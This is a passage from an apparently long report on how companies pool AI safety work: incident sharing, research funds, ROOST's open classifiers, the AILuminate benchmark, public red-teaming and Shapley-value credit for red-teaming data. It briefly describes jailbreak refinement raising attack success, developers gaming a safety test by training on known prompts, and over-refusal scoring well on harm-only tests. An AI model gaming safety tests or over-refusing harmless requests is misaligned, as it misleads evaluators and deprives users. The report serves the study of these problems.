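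The raw reports would be a club good and the advice a public good. Keeping the reports within the club protects the companies that file them, but a company could stay outside, keep its own failures secret and still use the advice for free. The draft does try to prevent free-riding among participants. They would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), and meet deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the Linux Foundation describes SAFE as focused on learning rather than blame or enforcement, so it is unclear what would happen to a participant that missed a deadline.

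Stricter duties could also discourage companies from joining. The Forum's brief recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reporting, because firms will share less if doing so could trigger a legal duty. It describes near misses as better suited to voluntary channels. SAFE would collect both near misses and serious incidents, so its drafters will have to decide which ones participants must report.

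SAFE could also help when an upstream developer and a downstream firm blame each other for a failure. The draft calls for a review of the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, the cloud service and the people operating the system. It could show, for instance, that the hospital's staff had turned off a filter or that the developer's update had broken it. The parties would then know who could have prevented the failure most cheaply, but SAFE would not make that party pay.

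On 2 September the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects for competing companies. The move makes it easier for NVIDIA's rivals to report failures, because NVIDIA no longer runs the organisation that would receive the reports. The draft says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings. But someone still has to pay for investigators, and the Foundation's announcement of the draft gives no budget for them.

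OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the Alliance at the time of the move, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups, but the Forum's confidentiality rules would presumably stop them from passing on what they learn there. A hospital that takes part in SAFE might therefore not learn about a jailbreak that Anthropic shares with Microsoft through the Forum.

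Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may add a third channel, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Members would gain less from hiding incidents if the authority could punish them for it, but the companies have not yet said what powers it would have.

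### A fund led by a government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger research fund than the Forum's. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems act as intended. In the first round it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, giving each up to £1 million (UK AI Security Institute). The project's funders include government bodies in Canada and Australia as well as OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic backed the project from the start, according to UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK's AI Security Institute* (2026).

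OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts its contribution at $7.5 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports the same contribution as £5.6 million, at about $1.34 to the pound. Business Today's article also says $7.5 million. The figure of 75 million in its web address is a slip, since $75 million would be about twice the whole fund.

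OpenAI's gift is therefore about a fifth of the £27 million and two and a half times what the Forum received from all its members in fiscal 2025. This is another sign that the Forum's members could afford to give it more.

A government-led fund avoids some of the problems of an industry pool. Taxpayers supply part of the money whether or not the companies contribute, and the institute can fund work that no company has a commercial reason to support. OpenAI says its gift does not affect which projects the institute selects, so a rival can contribute without worrying that OpenAI will direct the money towards its own products.

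But the fund pays for research in fields such as game theory, cryptography and cognitive science, and OpenAI hopes some of it will be useful even if today's main methods stop working. Published results may help every developer in a few years, but the fund doesn't pay for testing the hospital's model this year or for telling its developer about a jailbreak that a competitor found last week.

Companies may also find it easier to give money than to share findings. OpenAI could announce its gift and receive public credit for it, but a company that confidentially gives its rivals a list of jailbreaks gets no public credit and may reveal weaknesses in its own model.

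## Shared safety tools and tests: ROOST and AILuminate

Organisations can also share safety work by building a tool or a test once and letting others use it. The non-profit ROOST gives its tools to everyone, because a filter stays just as useful when many organisations use it. The industry group MLCommons keeps part of its AILuminate safety test secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass them. Both groups need someone to pay for work that many others will use, a problem that free software had long before AI.

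### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts data for banks, websites and governments. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could expose a server's private data. The flaw had been in the publicly available code for two years.

OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, which ACM Queue reckoned would buy 20 hours of a good programmer's time. News reports cited this figure, which excludes the project's other income. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, explained in an essay reproduced by Zeus News that its foundation also sold support contracts and consulting, though its total revenue never exceeded $1 million a year.

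Most of the contracts paid for features that a particular customer wanted. Very few paid for reviewing code or improving security, which would have helped every user. Only one member of the team had no other full-time job, and Marquess thought the project needed at least six. After the news broke, about 200 donations totaling roughly $9,000 arrived in a week.

On 24 April the Linux Foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected open-source projects. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total, according to Ars Technica. Five more joined in May, bringing the total to $5.4 million (eWeek, *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*, 2014). A year later it had grown to only about $5.5 million (eWeek, 2015).

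OpenSSL got only part of this money. The fund paid for two full-time developers and a security audit (The Linux Foundation, 2014), but did not disclose what they cost. Google or Microsoft could easily have paid for both alone, so a lack of money doesn't explain the earlier neglect. Each company could use OpenSSL for free and hope that someone else was checking it. Heartbleed made the risk obvious to all of them.

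### ROOST's free tools

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) raised its money without waiting for a comparable failure. At its launch in February 2025, it announced more than $27 million for its first four years (ROOST, 2025). Its president later gave the figure as $28 million (François, in *Launching ROOST*). Either amount is nearly four times what the Core Infrastructure Initiative could spend each year. ROOST's founding partners include Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations, but it did not say how much each partner gave.

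Discord had a particular reason to contribute because it had once been forced to build its own tools. It used to buy content screening from Smyte, but Twitter acquired Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord's chief legal officer told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same things privately (*An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, 2025). This is the duplicated spending in Tsoy's model, but among online platforms instead of AI firms.

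ROOST's partners agreed to use its tools and contribute code. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among the partners at launch, but they can use the tools for free. According to *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025), ROOST got its main tools from other companies. Discord donated Osprey, which applies a platform's rules automatically and helps staff investigate abuse. ROOST bought Coop, which organises the work of human reviewers, from Cove.

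ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* reports that Osprey processes over 45 million events a day at the social network Bluesky and triggers more than 100,000 enforcement actions. Later in 2026, ROOST's head of product reported more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as Bluesky and Discord (Shen, in *Osprey 1.1.0*).

ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports that an unnamed adopter with tens of millions of users estimated that switching to Coop cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. This estimate is the main evidence for Coop, and it excludes the wages of the people who review harmful content.

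### gpt-oss-safeguard

ROOST also helped OpenAI release gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text. The user supplies a written policy and the text to check, and the model writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The user can change a rule just by editing the policy, whereas older classifiers learn fixed rules from thousands of labelled examples and have to be retrained.

This could help the school in the running example, which removed its host's filter because the filter blocked biology homework. The school could write a policy that allows questions about reproduction and disease but forbids instructions for making a weapon.

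OpenAI paid to train gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two versions, both adapted from the company's gpt-oss models and based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI had trained that tool by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. ROOST, Discord and two other companies tested early versions. The licence lets anyone use, change or sell the model, and OpenAI can't withdraw it the way Twitter withdrew Smyte.

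The free versions are less accurate than the tool OpenAI kept, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

| Model | All policies correct at once | F1 score on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (not released) | 52.2% | 81.3% |
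| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 76.7% |

In the first column, the model gets credit only if it judges a text correctly under every policy supplied. This is a hard test, because a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. On this measure, the larger free version closes about 70% of the gap between the original gpt-oss model and Safety Reasoner. The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. ToxicChat is a public test made from real users' messages to a chatbot.

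Outside tests are less encouraging. In *SafePro* (2026), which tests AI agents that do professional work, the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard detected only 50.5% of unsafe instructions, and Qwen3Guard, a free classifier with fixed rules, detected 10.9%. In November 2026, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues at Reflection reported in *Iris Content Guard* that both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard scored more than 10 F1 points below Reflection's classifier, Iris, while using at least twice as much computing. The comparison used Reflection's own test and a Reflection policy that Iris had learned in training. But OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

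Reflection, a member of the Nemotron Coalition, released Iris separately for anyone to use.

Users of gpt-oss-safeguard don't have to contribute anything in return. They can report problems and share policies through the ROOST Model Community, and OpenAI has committed to using their feedback in future versions (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*). OpenAI therefore gets some free testing from users who choose to help. Hugging Face listed 5,595 downloads of the larger version in one month, but a download doesn't show that a firm used the model.

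Several other developers added free models to the community in 2026, including Roblox, Zentropi and the Canadian research institute Mila. Mistral contributed Shieldstral, which it had built to screen its own training data and moderate its products (Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*). A company that has already paid for a tool it needs loses little by publishing it, unless the tool gives it an advantage over rivals. Such donations depend on what large companies happen to need. At the end of 2025, François noted that some of the most urgent tools for child safety were still unavailable.

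### What a small deployer still pays for

The gpt-oss-safeguard weights are free, but whoever runs the models must still pay for the hardware. The larger model needs an H100, an expensive data-centre chip, while the smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory (TechInformed). Both write out their reasoning for every text they check, which takes time and computing power. OpenAI limits this by using fast classifiers to decide which content needs closer checking. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of the computing in some of its recent launches.

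Shieldstral is cheaper because it answers a single yes-or-no question without writing out its reasoning, and it can run on one consumer graphics card. Ponak observes that cost often determines whether a firm checks every exchange or only a sample.

Someone also has to write the policy, and even experienced teams struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). OpenAI published ready-made policies on six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, and the school could start with these. The hospital would have to find or write rules on matters such as drug doses. If it published them, other hospitals could avoid repeating the work, but the hospital would gain little from preparing them for others. ROOST collects such policies and shares them for free.

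Checking the messages a filter flags may cost more than running it. Suppose pupils send the homework tutor 10,000 messages a day, 20 of them harmful. When Ovalle and colleagues set Iris to flag no more than 5% of the safe requests in their test, it caught 78.6% of the harmful ones. At those rates, the school's filter would flag about 16 harmful messages and 499 safe ones a day, and a teacher would have to read all 515 to find the 16.

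Ordinary homework questions may cause fewer false alarms than the test did. But the school would have to label some of its own conversations to find out, as Ovalle and colleagues advise. Published scores are a poor substitute, because a classifier can do well on a public test whose rules match its training and still misapply a school's unusual policy. ROOST (2026) reports that its users repeatedly complain about the lack of reliable tests for comparing these classifiers.

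### How AILuminate works

AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. MLCommons, a non-profit whose members come from companies and universities, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a Singapore government agency. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version.

The test covers 12 kinds of hazard:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes and sex-related crimes
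- child sexual exploitation, and other sexual content
- weapons of mass destruction
- suicide and self-harm
- hate and defamation
- privacy and intellectual property
- specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections

MLCommons bought new prompts from three suppliers and divided them at random into a practice set and a secret official set. Each set has 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard. Some prompts ask for harmful content directly, while others give a simple excuse, such as the user claiming to be an AI safety researcher. On its website, MLCommons calls all 12,000 practice prompts public, but according to Ghosh and colleagues, only a tenth are free to download. Developers have to request the rest.

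Several language models judge the answers together. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further on answers labelled by a vote of three people. Others are general models given instructions for the task. Using several reduces the risk that a judge made by one developer will favour that developer's chatbot. MLCommons designed the group to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly marks many safe answers as harmful.

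The grade depends mainly on how a chatbot compares with a reference score. To set that score, MLCommons finds the two safest chatbots that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and takes the worse of their two results. If *S* is the percentage of a chatbot's answers that break the rules, its relative score is

*S*\* = *S* / *S*_ref

where *S*_ref is the reference score. Because the judges make similar mistakes on the reference models, dividing by this score cancels out much of their error.

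| Grade | Rule | Harmful answers if the reference score is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | *S*\* of 0.5 or less | Up to 1% |
| Good | *S*\* between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | *S*\* from 1.5 to just under 3 | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | *S*\* of 3 or more | 6% or more |

The standard rises as open models improve. If the reference score falls from 2% to 1%, a chatbot with 2% harmful answers drops from Good to Fair without getting any worse. This encourages developers to keep investing in safety, but it also gives them a small reason not to help the makers of the reference models, since safer reference models would lower everyone else's grades.

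### Why MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret

If the official prompts were public, a developer could train its chatbot to refuse those 12,000 requests and earn a high grade, even if it still answered other similar requests. Buyers could no longer rely on the grade. A published test is therefore not quite a public good, because one developer's misuse can make it less valuable to everyone else. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set and use to look for signs of this kind of training.

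The exact models that judge the answers are secret for a similar reason. A developer that had them could use them to block every answer they marked as harmful. Its chatbot would get a perfect score but could still give harmful answers that the judges missed.

Secrecy also lets MLCommons decide who gets an official grade and on what terms. Official testing is therefore a club good, unlike the practice prompts, which are a public good because anyone can download them. MLCommons forbids developers to advertise a grade for a chatbot whose weights, standing instructions or filters differ from those it tested. It can withdraw the right to use its trademark, correct false claims publicly or ban a chatbot permanently.

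A downstream firm such as the bank can read the published grades for free when choosing a model, but under this rule the grade no longer applies to its chatbot once it adds its own standing instructions. The bank could request the practice prompts and run them with MLCommons' open software, but it would still need its own way of judging the answers.

MLCommons could also charge for official tests. It gives no price on its website and asks developers to fill in a form. The tests are ready in English and French, and a Hindi version is in development. One part of the website lists the Chinese version as available, while another lists it as in development. The French version could help test Apertus in one of Switzerland's national languages.

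### Can companies fund a test of their own products?

AILuminate depends on sponsors and on people from many organisations who give their time. MLCommons' web page *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, which reports 109 models tested so far, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the organisations in the working group. All of them build models that could score badly on a safety test, so an obvious worry is that they will fund a test their own models can pass.

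Several of MLCommons' rules make it harder for a company to improve its own grade. The secret prompts and judges are the main protection, as long as they stay secret from the participating companies. MLCommons also divides its board seats among universities, small companies and large companies. When it chose the prompt suppliers, six members scored the bids and a seventh, who gave no scores, managed the process.

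MLCommons included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first published results because the public was most interested in them. Sponsors outside this group could choose whether to take part, so a sponsor that expected a bad grade could stay out. MLCommons also tested OLMo, an older open model from a non-profit, to show how a chatbot with less safety training would do.

These safeguards do less to prevent companies from influencing what the test covers. The working group chose the hazards by consensus, and the first version left out expert attackers, an omission that helps every developer. In an early study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of attack prompts from 8% to 78% by refining them in fewer than five rounds. MLCommons has since drafted a separate jailbreak test, but its policy for drafts is to focus on open-weight models and publish results without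 naming the models. For now, buyers can compare named chatbots only on the original, easier test.

Enforcement may also be difficult. MLCommons relies partly on periodic declarations from developers to check that they follow its rules, and it could lose money and staff time if it banned a large developer. A government could pay for the test instead, but it would probably still need the developers' expertise. The present arrangement is more credible than a company's report on its own chatbot, because no single company controls the questions, the judging and the publication of results.

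### Public red-teaming exercises

Members of the public can also supply the labour for safety testing. In October 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence and an unnamed US government partner held a testing event at CAMLIS, a computer security conference. They chose testers from the 30 highest scorers in that year's earlier exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so they found skilled attackers without a long search.

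Kennedy and colleagues describe tests of office software at CAMLIS, including tools that make videos or answer questions about documents. Four owners of AI products applied to have their software tested. Two teams tried to make it produce six kinds of harmful output. They also judged whether the institute's published list of AI risks was useful for planning such attacks.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that these exercises help small and medium-sized firms that could not otherwise test their products properly. Some of these researchers work for Humane Intelligence, so they have an interest in the method's success. The bank could apply to a similar event, but few firms are selected, and it would need new tests whenever it changed its chatbot.

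Faults in one company's office software mainly concern that company and its customers. If the company could have hired its own testers, the public is paying for something the company should buy itself. Public funding is easier to justify for a third exercise, in which Humane Intelligence and Singapore's government looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. The results provided data for building new tests.

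## Measuring what each contributor's safety data is worth

A consortium such as the Nemotron Coalition could reward members for their red-teaming data only if it knew how much safer each member's data made the model. Counting prompts isn't enough, because a thousand new prompts may add nothing to what the model already learned from another member's prompts.

### The Shapley value

Suppose the bank, the school and the hospital each collect red-teaming data for a shared model. The bank and the school mostly record the same common jailbreaks, while the hospital records requests for dangerous medical advice. They train the model on every combination of the three datasets and count how many harmful answers each one eliminates.

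| Data used in training | Harmful answers removed per 1,000 test prompts |
|---|---|
| Bank | 40 |
| School | 40 |
| Hospital | 30 |
| Bank and school | 50 |
| Bank and hospital | 70 |
| School and hospital | 70 |
| All three | 80 |

A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over every order in which the contributors could join. For contributor *i*, it is

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

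where *v* is the value of a group of datasets, *P* is the group that joined before *i*, and the sum runs over all *n*! orders.

Three contributors can join in six orders. The bank adds 40 in the three orders where it joins before the school, and 10 in the three where it joins afterwards, so its Shapley value is 25. The school's is also 25. The hospital adds 30 whenever it joins, so its value is 30. The three values add up to 80, the full improvement.

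A method that takes less computation removes one dataset at a time from the full collection. Without the bank's data, the improvement falls from 80 to 70, so the bank gets a credit of 10. The school also gets 10, and the hospital gets 30. The credits total 50, which leaves 30 of the 80 uncredited.

The missing 30 are harmful answers that either the bank's data or the school's data would remove. Removing only one dataset does not bring them back, so that method gives neither party credit for them. The Shapley value splits the 30 equally, so each party gets credit for 15 of them plus the 10 that only its own data removes, for a total of 25. The overlap still reduces the bank's credit, which would have been 40 if the school had not collected similar examples.

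Payments based on removing one dataset at a time could therefore drive away useful contributors. The bank and the school would receive a combined credit of 20, but the model would lose 50 if both left. Crediting each dataset with what it achieves alone would instead give too much credit, a total of 110 for an improvement of 80.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues explain in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions. A dataset that never adds anything gets no credit. Two datasets that always add the same amount get equal credit. The credits add up to the total improvement. If a group adds the scores from two tests, each dataset's credit is the sum of its credits on the separate tests.

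### Attacks that succeed and attacks that teach

In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the Shapley value to red-teaming data. They treat each kind of jailbreak as a contributor and measure how much safer a model becomes when its defenders use examples of that kind.

One experiment ranked ten kinds of jailbreak by how often each broke an undefended Llama model and by how much a defence built from that kind alone helped. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One kind that never broke the undefended model was the second most useful for defence, while the kind that broke it most often ranked seventh. The experiment used a single small model, and the defence consisted of examples in the model's prompt instead of further training. Even so, a consortium that paid for prompts according to how often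 they broke the model might reward the wrong contributors.

Zhou and colleagues also distinguish dividing credit from choosing which data to use. Suppose the hospital's data removed only 20 harmful answers instead of 30, still without overlapping with anyone else's. Its Shapley value would be 20, while the bank's and the school's would each be 25. But if the developer could train on only two datasets, it should choose the hospital's and one of the others, which together would remove 60 harmful answers. The bank's and the school's would remove only 50 together, despite their higher Shapley values.

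### Valuing nine datasets with nine training runs

Calculating exact Shapley values normally requires a training run for every combination of datasets, which means seven runs for three datasets and 511 for nine. Zhou and colleagues reduce the work by testing a sample of combinations and training a small program to predict the results for the rest.

Tamine and colleagues found another shortcut, which applies to a common family of alignment methods. These methods show a model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. If training worked perfectly, each dataset would change the relative log-probability of two answers by the same amount, whichever datasets the model had already learned from. One could then train a separate model on each dataset and add up the changes. For a group of datasets *S*, the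 score of an answer *y* is

*s*(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + Σ [log πᵢ(*y*) − log π₀(*y*)]

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to the answer, πᵢ is the probability after training on dataset *i* alone, and the sum covers the datasets in *S*.

Datasets can overlap even though their scores add up. Suppose the original model favours a harmful answer over a refusal by 1 on this scale, and the bank's data and the school's data each move the comparison by 2 towards the refusal. Either dataset alone is enough to make the model choose the refusal. Adding the second increases the refusal's lead from 1 to 3 but doesn't change the model's choice on this prompt.

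Tamine and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with scored answers. They divided it into nine sources by where the prompts came from. For each prompt, they used the best answer as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one. They worked with four small models from the SmolLM, Qwen, Llama and Phi families.

To check the shortcut, they also trained models on three, six and all nine sources, one source after another. The predicted scores differed from the real ones by at most twice the variation from repeating the same training with a different random seed.

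They then calculated the Shapley values. For each prompt, the original model generated 16 answers, and they used each of the 512 possible combinations of sources (including none) to select the answer with the highest predicted score. They rated the selected answers with three reward models, which are programs that score answers. A source with a high value under one reward model usually had a high value under the others too. Several sources contributed almost nothing, including most of those from the Flan collection.

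The method can only rank answers the original model has already given, which is its main limitation for safety data. If all 16 of the model's answers to a request are harmful, the method cannot credit any dataset with teaching it to refuse. The reward models also rated answers in general, so the results do not show which sources reduced harm. Developers usually mix their datasets instead of training on them one at a time. On the smallest model, the two ways of training led to different choices of the better answer in 1.3% to 3.0% of test pairs.

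### Credit depends on the test

A dataset's Shapley value reflects only what the chosen test measures. If the test counts only harmful answers, the dataset with the highest value is one that teaches the model to refuse every request. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues avoid this by also counting how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Language causes a similar problem. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave a small Llama model 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, in English and in machine translation into five other languages, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers.

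| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Swahili | 8 |
| Bengali | 8 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Tagalog | 5 |

The five other languages together produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375. If a contributor supplied Swahili data that eliminated all eight unsafe Swahili answers, the data's Shapley value would be zero on the English test, which had no unsafe answers left to remove. On a test combining all six languages, the same data would remove about 18 unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts.

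The exact rates are uncertain because Gaikwad tested only one model and no native speakers checked the translations or the classifier's labels. Gaikwad also left out 25 copyright requests, because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Including them would have made the model's poor Yoruba look like safe behaviour, and someone might have received credit for it.

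Developers have noticed the same gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks, acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Translating English tests helps only partly, because the translated tests can miss harms that have no English equivalent. Automated judges can also be unreliable. In a joint exercise led by Singapore, their verdicts differed from human experts' in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

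The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately for each language instead of as a single score. A consortium that pays for data would still have to combine them. Suppose the bank's data removes 20 harmful answers per 1,000 English prompts and does nothing in Swahili, while a Kenyan hospital's data removes 100 per 1,000 Swahili prompts and does nothing in English. If the two languages count equally, the bank is credited with removing 10 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts and the hospital with 50. If English makes up 95% of the score, the bank is credited with 19 and the hospital with only 5. The members who set these weights are deciding how much each contributor gets paid, and English-speaking members have a reason to prefer the 95% weighting.

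### Copies, false names and honest data

When contributors are paid according to their calculated credit, they have a reason to manipulate the calculation. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example in which two sellers offer identical data and each has a Shapley value of one half. If one of them sells a second copy, its share rises to two-thirds, even though the extra copy doesn't improve the buyer's model.

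The school could do the same by submitting its data twice under two names. Credit for the 30 harmful answers that its data and the bank's both remove would then be split three ways, and the school would get two of the shares. The school's credit would rise from 25 to 30, and the bank's would fall to 20.

Removing one dataset at a time doesn't reward copying. Each of the school's copies makes the other unnecessary, so the school's credit falls from 10 to zero. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that, when datasets overlap and copies add nothing, this method resists copying but the Shapley value does not. The Banzhaf value, which averages what a dataset adds to every possible group of the others and counts each group equally, also resists copying. In the example, the school's Banzhaf credit stays at 25 when it adds the copy, but the bank's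 falls from 25 to 17.5, so the credits no longer add up to 80.

A contributor can also gain credit by splitting its dataset. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) explains that this happens because some data is useful only in combination. Suppose the bank's examples and the hospital's fix a fault together, but neither set helps alone. Each party gets half the credit. If the bank divides its examples into two parts that are both essential and submits them under different names, each of the three datasets gets a third of the credit, so the bank gets two-thirds. Measuring credit by removing one dataset at a time works even worse here, because the bank would get full credit for each part and so double its total.

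*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an organiser can rule out false names by checking, for example, business registrations. This is realistic for a coalition of known companies but harder for an open call on the internet. The paper then looks for a payment rule under which contributors do best by being honest.

In their scheme, the organiser keeps a set of test examples *T* that no contributor has seen. It values a dataset *D* by

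*v*(*D*) = log *p*(*T* | *D*) − log *p*(*T*)

which measures how much more probable the hidden examples look to a model that has learned from *D*. The organiser then uses these values to calculate Shapley values. A contributor that doesn't know *T* can expect to earn the most by submitting its true data, as long as the others do so too. Submitting copies backfires because they make the model too sure of itself, and this score penalises confident mistakes heavily.

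Sim and colleagues tested the scheme on four small prediction tasks, including diagnosing heart disease. One of three contributors tried five kinds of dishonesty: withholding half its data, corrupting the labels, submitting everything three times, inventing mislabelled examples and adding noise to the inputs. In every task, the contributor got the highest Shapley value, on average, by being honest. This advantage could disappear if the hidden examples were very noisy. When the organiser capped payments, the contributor could earn as much by submitting three copies as by being honest.

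The proof covers only Bayesian models, which calculate probabilities directly from stated assumptions. Developers do not train large language models this way, so a consortium pooling red-teaming data could not rely on the proof. The consortium could still use a hidden test, as MLCommons does for AILuminate, to stop contributors from tailoring their data to the questions.

### Paying with a better model

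A group can also reward contributors without money by giving those who contribute more a better model. Rachael Sim and other colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind in 2020. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, describe how it works. The largest contributor receives the full model, and every other contributor *i* receives a version with the value

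*r*ᵢ = (φᵢ/φ_max)^ρ · *v*(*N*)

where φ_max is the largest Shapley value and *v*(*N*) is the value of the full model. The organiser can produce the weaker versions by adding noise to the model's parameters. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much contributions matter. At 0 everyone gets the full model.

Filter and colleagues also propose measuring each contribution as a percentage improvement instead of an absolute one. Their 2025 paper *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* suggests another rule, under which each member of any pair gains equally from the other's participation. The table applies these rules to the bank, the school and the hospital.

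| Rule | Harmful answers removed from the bank's and school's models | From the hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, ρ = 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Shapley value, ρ = 1/2 | 73 | 80 |
| Shapley value, ρ = 1 | 67 | 80 |
| Percentage improvement, ρ = 1 | 55 | 80 |
| Equal gains for each pair | 70 | 80 |

All of these rules leave the parties better off than working alone would, but they work only if the organiser keeps the full model's weights private.

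A more serious objection applies to safety, though it is inferred from how these schemes work and is not a finding of the papers. A firm that receives a weaker sales-forecasting model bears most of the loss itself, but when a firm receives a less safe chatbot, much of the harm falls on its users, who had no part in the agreement.

Suppose a small clinic joins the group with data that removes three more harmful answers per 1,000, bringing the full model's total to 83. With ρ = 1, the clinic's Shapley value of 3 is a tenth of the hospital's, so the clinic's model removes only about 8. The clinic's patients would face roughly 75 more harmful answers per 1,000 test prompts than the hospital's patients, even though they did not decide how much data the clinic collected and probably couldn't tell that its model was weaker.

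The threat of getting a weaker model might make everyone contribute more, so that even the weaker versions end up safer than they would otherwise have been. That may work for a bank that can easily afford more red-teaming, but less well for a clinic with nobody to do it. A scandal at the clinic could also hurt the other members if the public blames the shared model. The group could instead give every member the same safety training and vary what each one pays, which requires a rule for dividing the cost.

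Weaker models are not always necessary as an incentive either. In *Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an organiser wants the jointly trained model to be as accurate as possible. If the organiser can see what each member pays to collect data, its best plan is to give everyone the full model and ask each member for as much data as that member would provide before preferring to train a model alone. Weaker models become useful when the organiser can't see these costs, because a member that can collect data cheaply might otherwise claim high costs and ask for a smaller quota. The group could fairly easily verify that the clinic has limited staff, so it would have little reason to give the clinic a weaker model.

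### Exchanging data one for one

Some organisations cannot pay one another for data. Hospitals, for example, may face legal limits on selling patient records. For such cases, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, propose that each pair of members swap equal amounts, up to the smaller of their two collections. If member *i* collects *x*ᵢ examples, the total it can use is

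*t*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + Σ min(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other members.

Suppose each of five parties pays 1 to collect an example, and one more example is worth 100 divided by the number the party can already use. A party working alone stops at 100 examples. If the five share everything, they stop at a total of 100, because each counts only its own benefit. Under one-for-one exchange, an extra example can bring in four more from the other parties, so each party gains by collecting until one more example is worth only a fifth of its cost.

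| Arrangement | Each party collects | Each party can use |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 100 |
| Full sharing, with equal work | 20 | 100 |
| One-for-one exchange, at its best | 100 | 500 |

In this example, 500 is also the best amount for the group, but the parties might not reach it. If they all stop at 20, none of them gains by collecting a 21st example alone, because nobody else has an extra example to trade for it. They can stay at any amount between 20 and 100 for the same reason.

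Hakim and colleagues therefore have an organiser ask the members about their costs and benefits and calculate the highest amounts that can persist. They prove that no other set of contributions under the exchange rule could make one member better off without making another worse off. Members also have no reason to lie about their costs if the organiser can exclude anyone who delivers too little and give no credit for extra data. Without this enforcement, a member could understate its willingness to collect data so that the others had to collect more. It could then collect more than it had promised and swap the extra examples for theirs.

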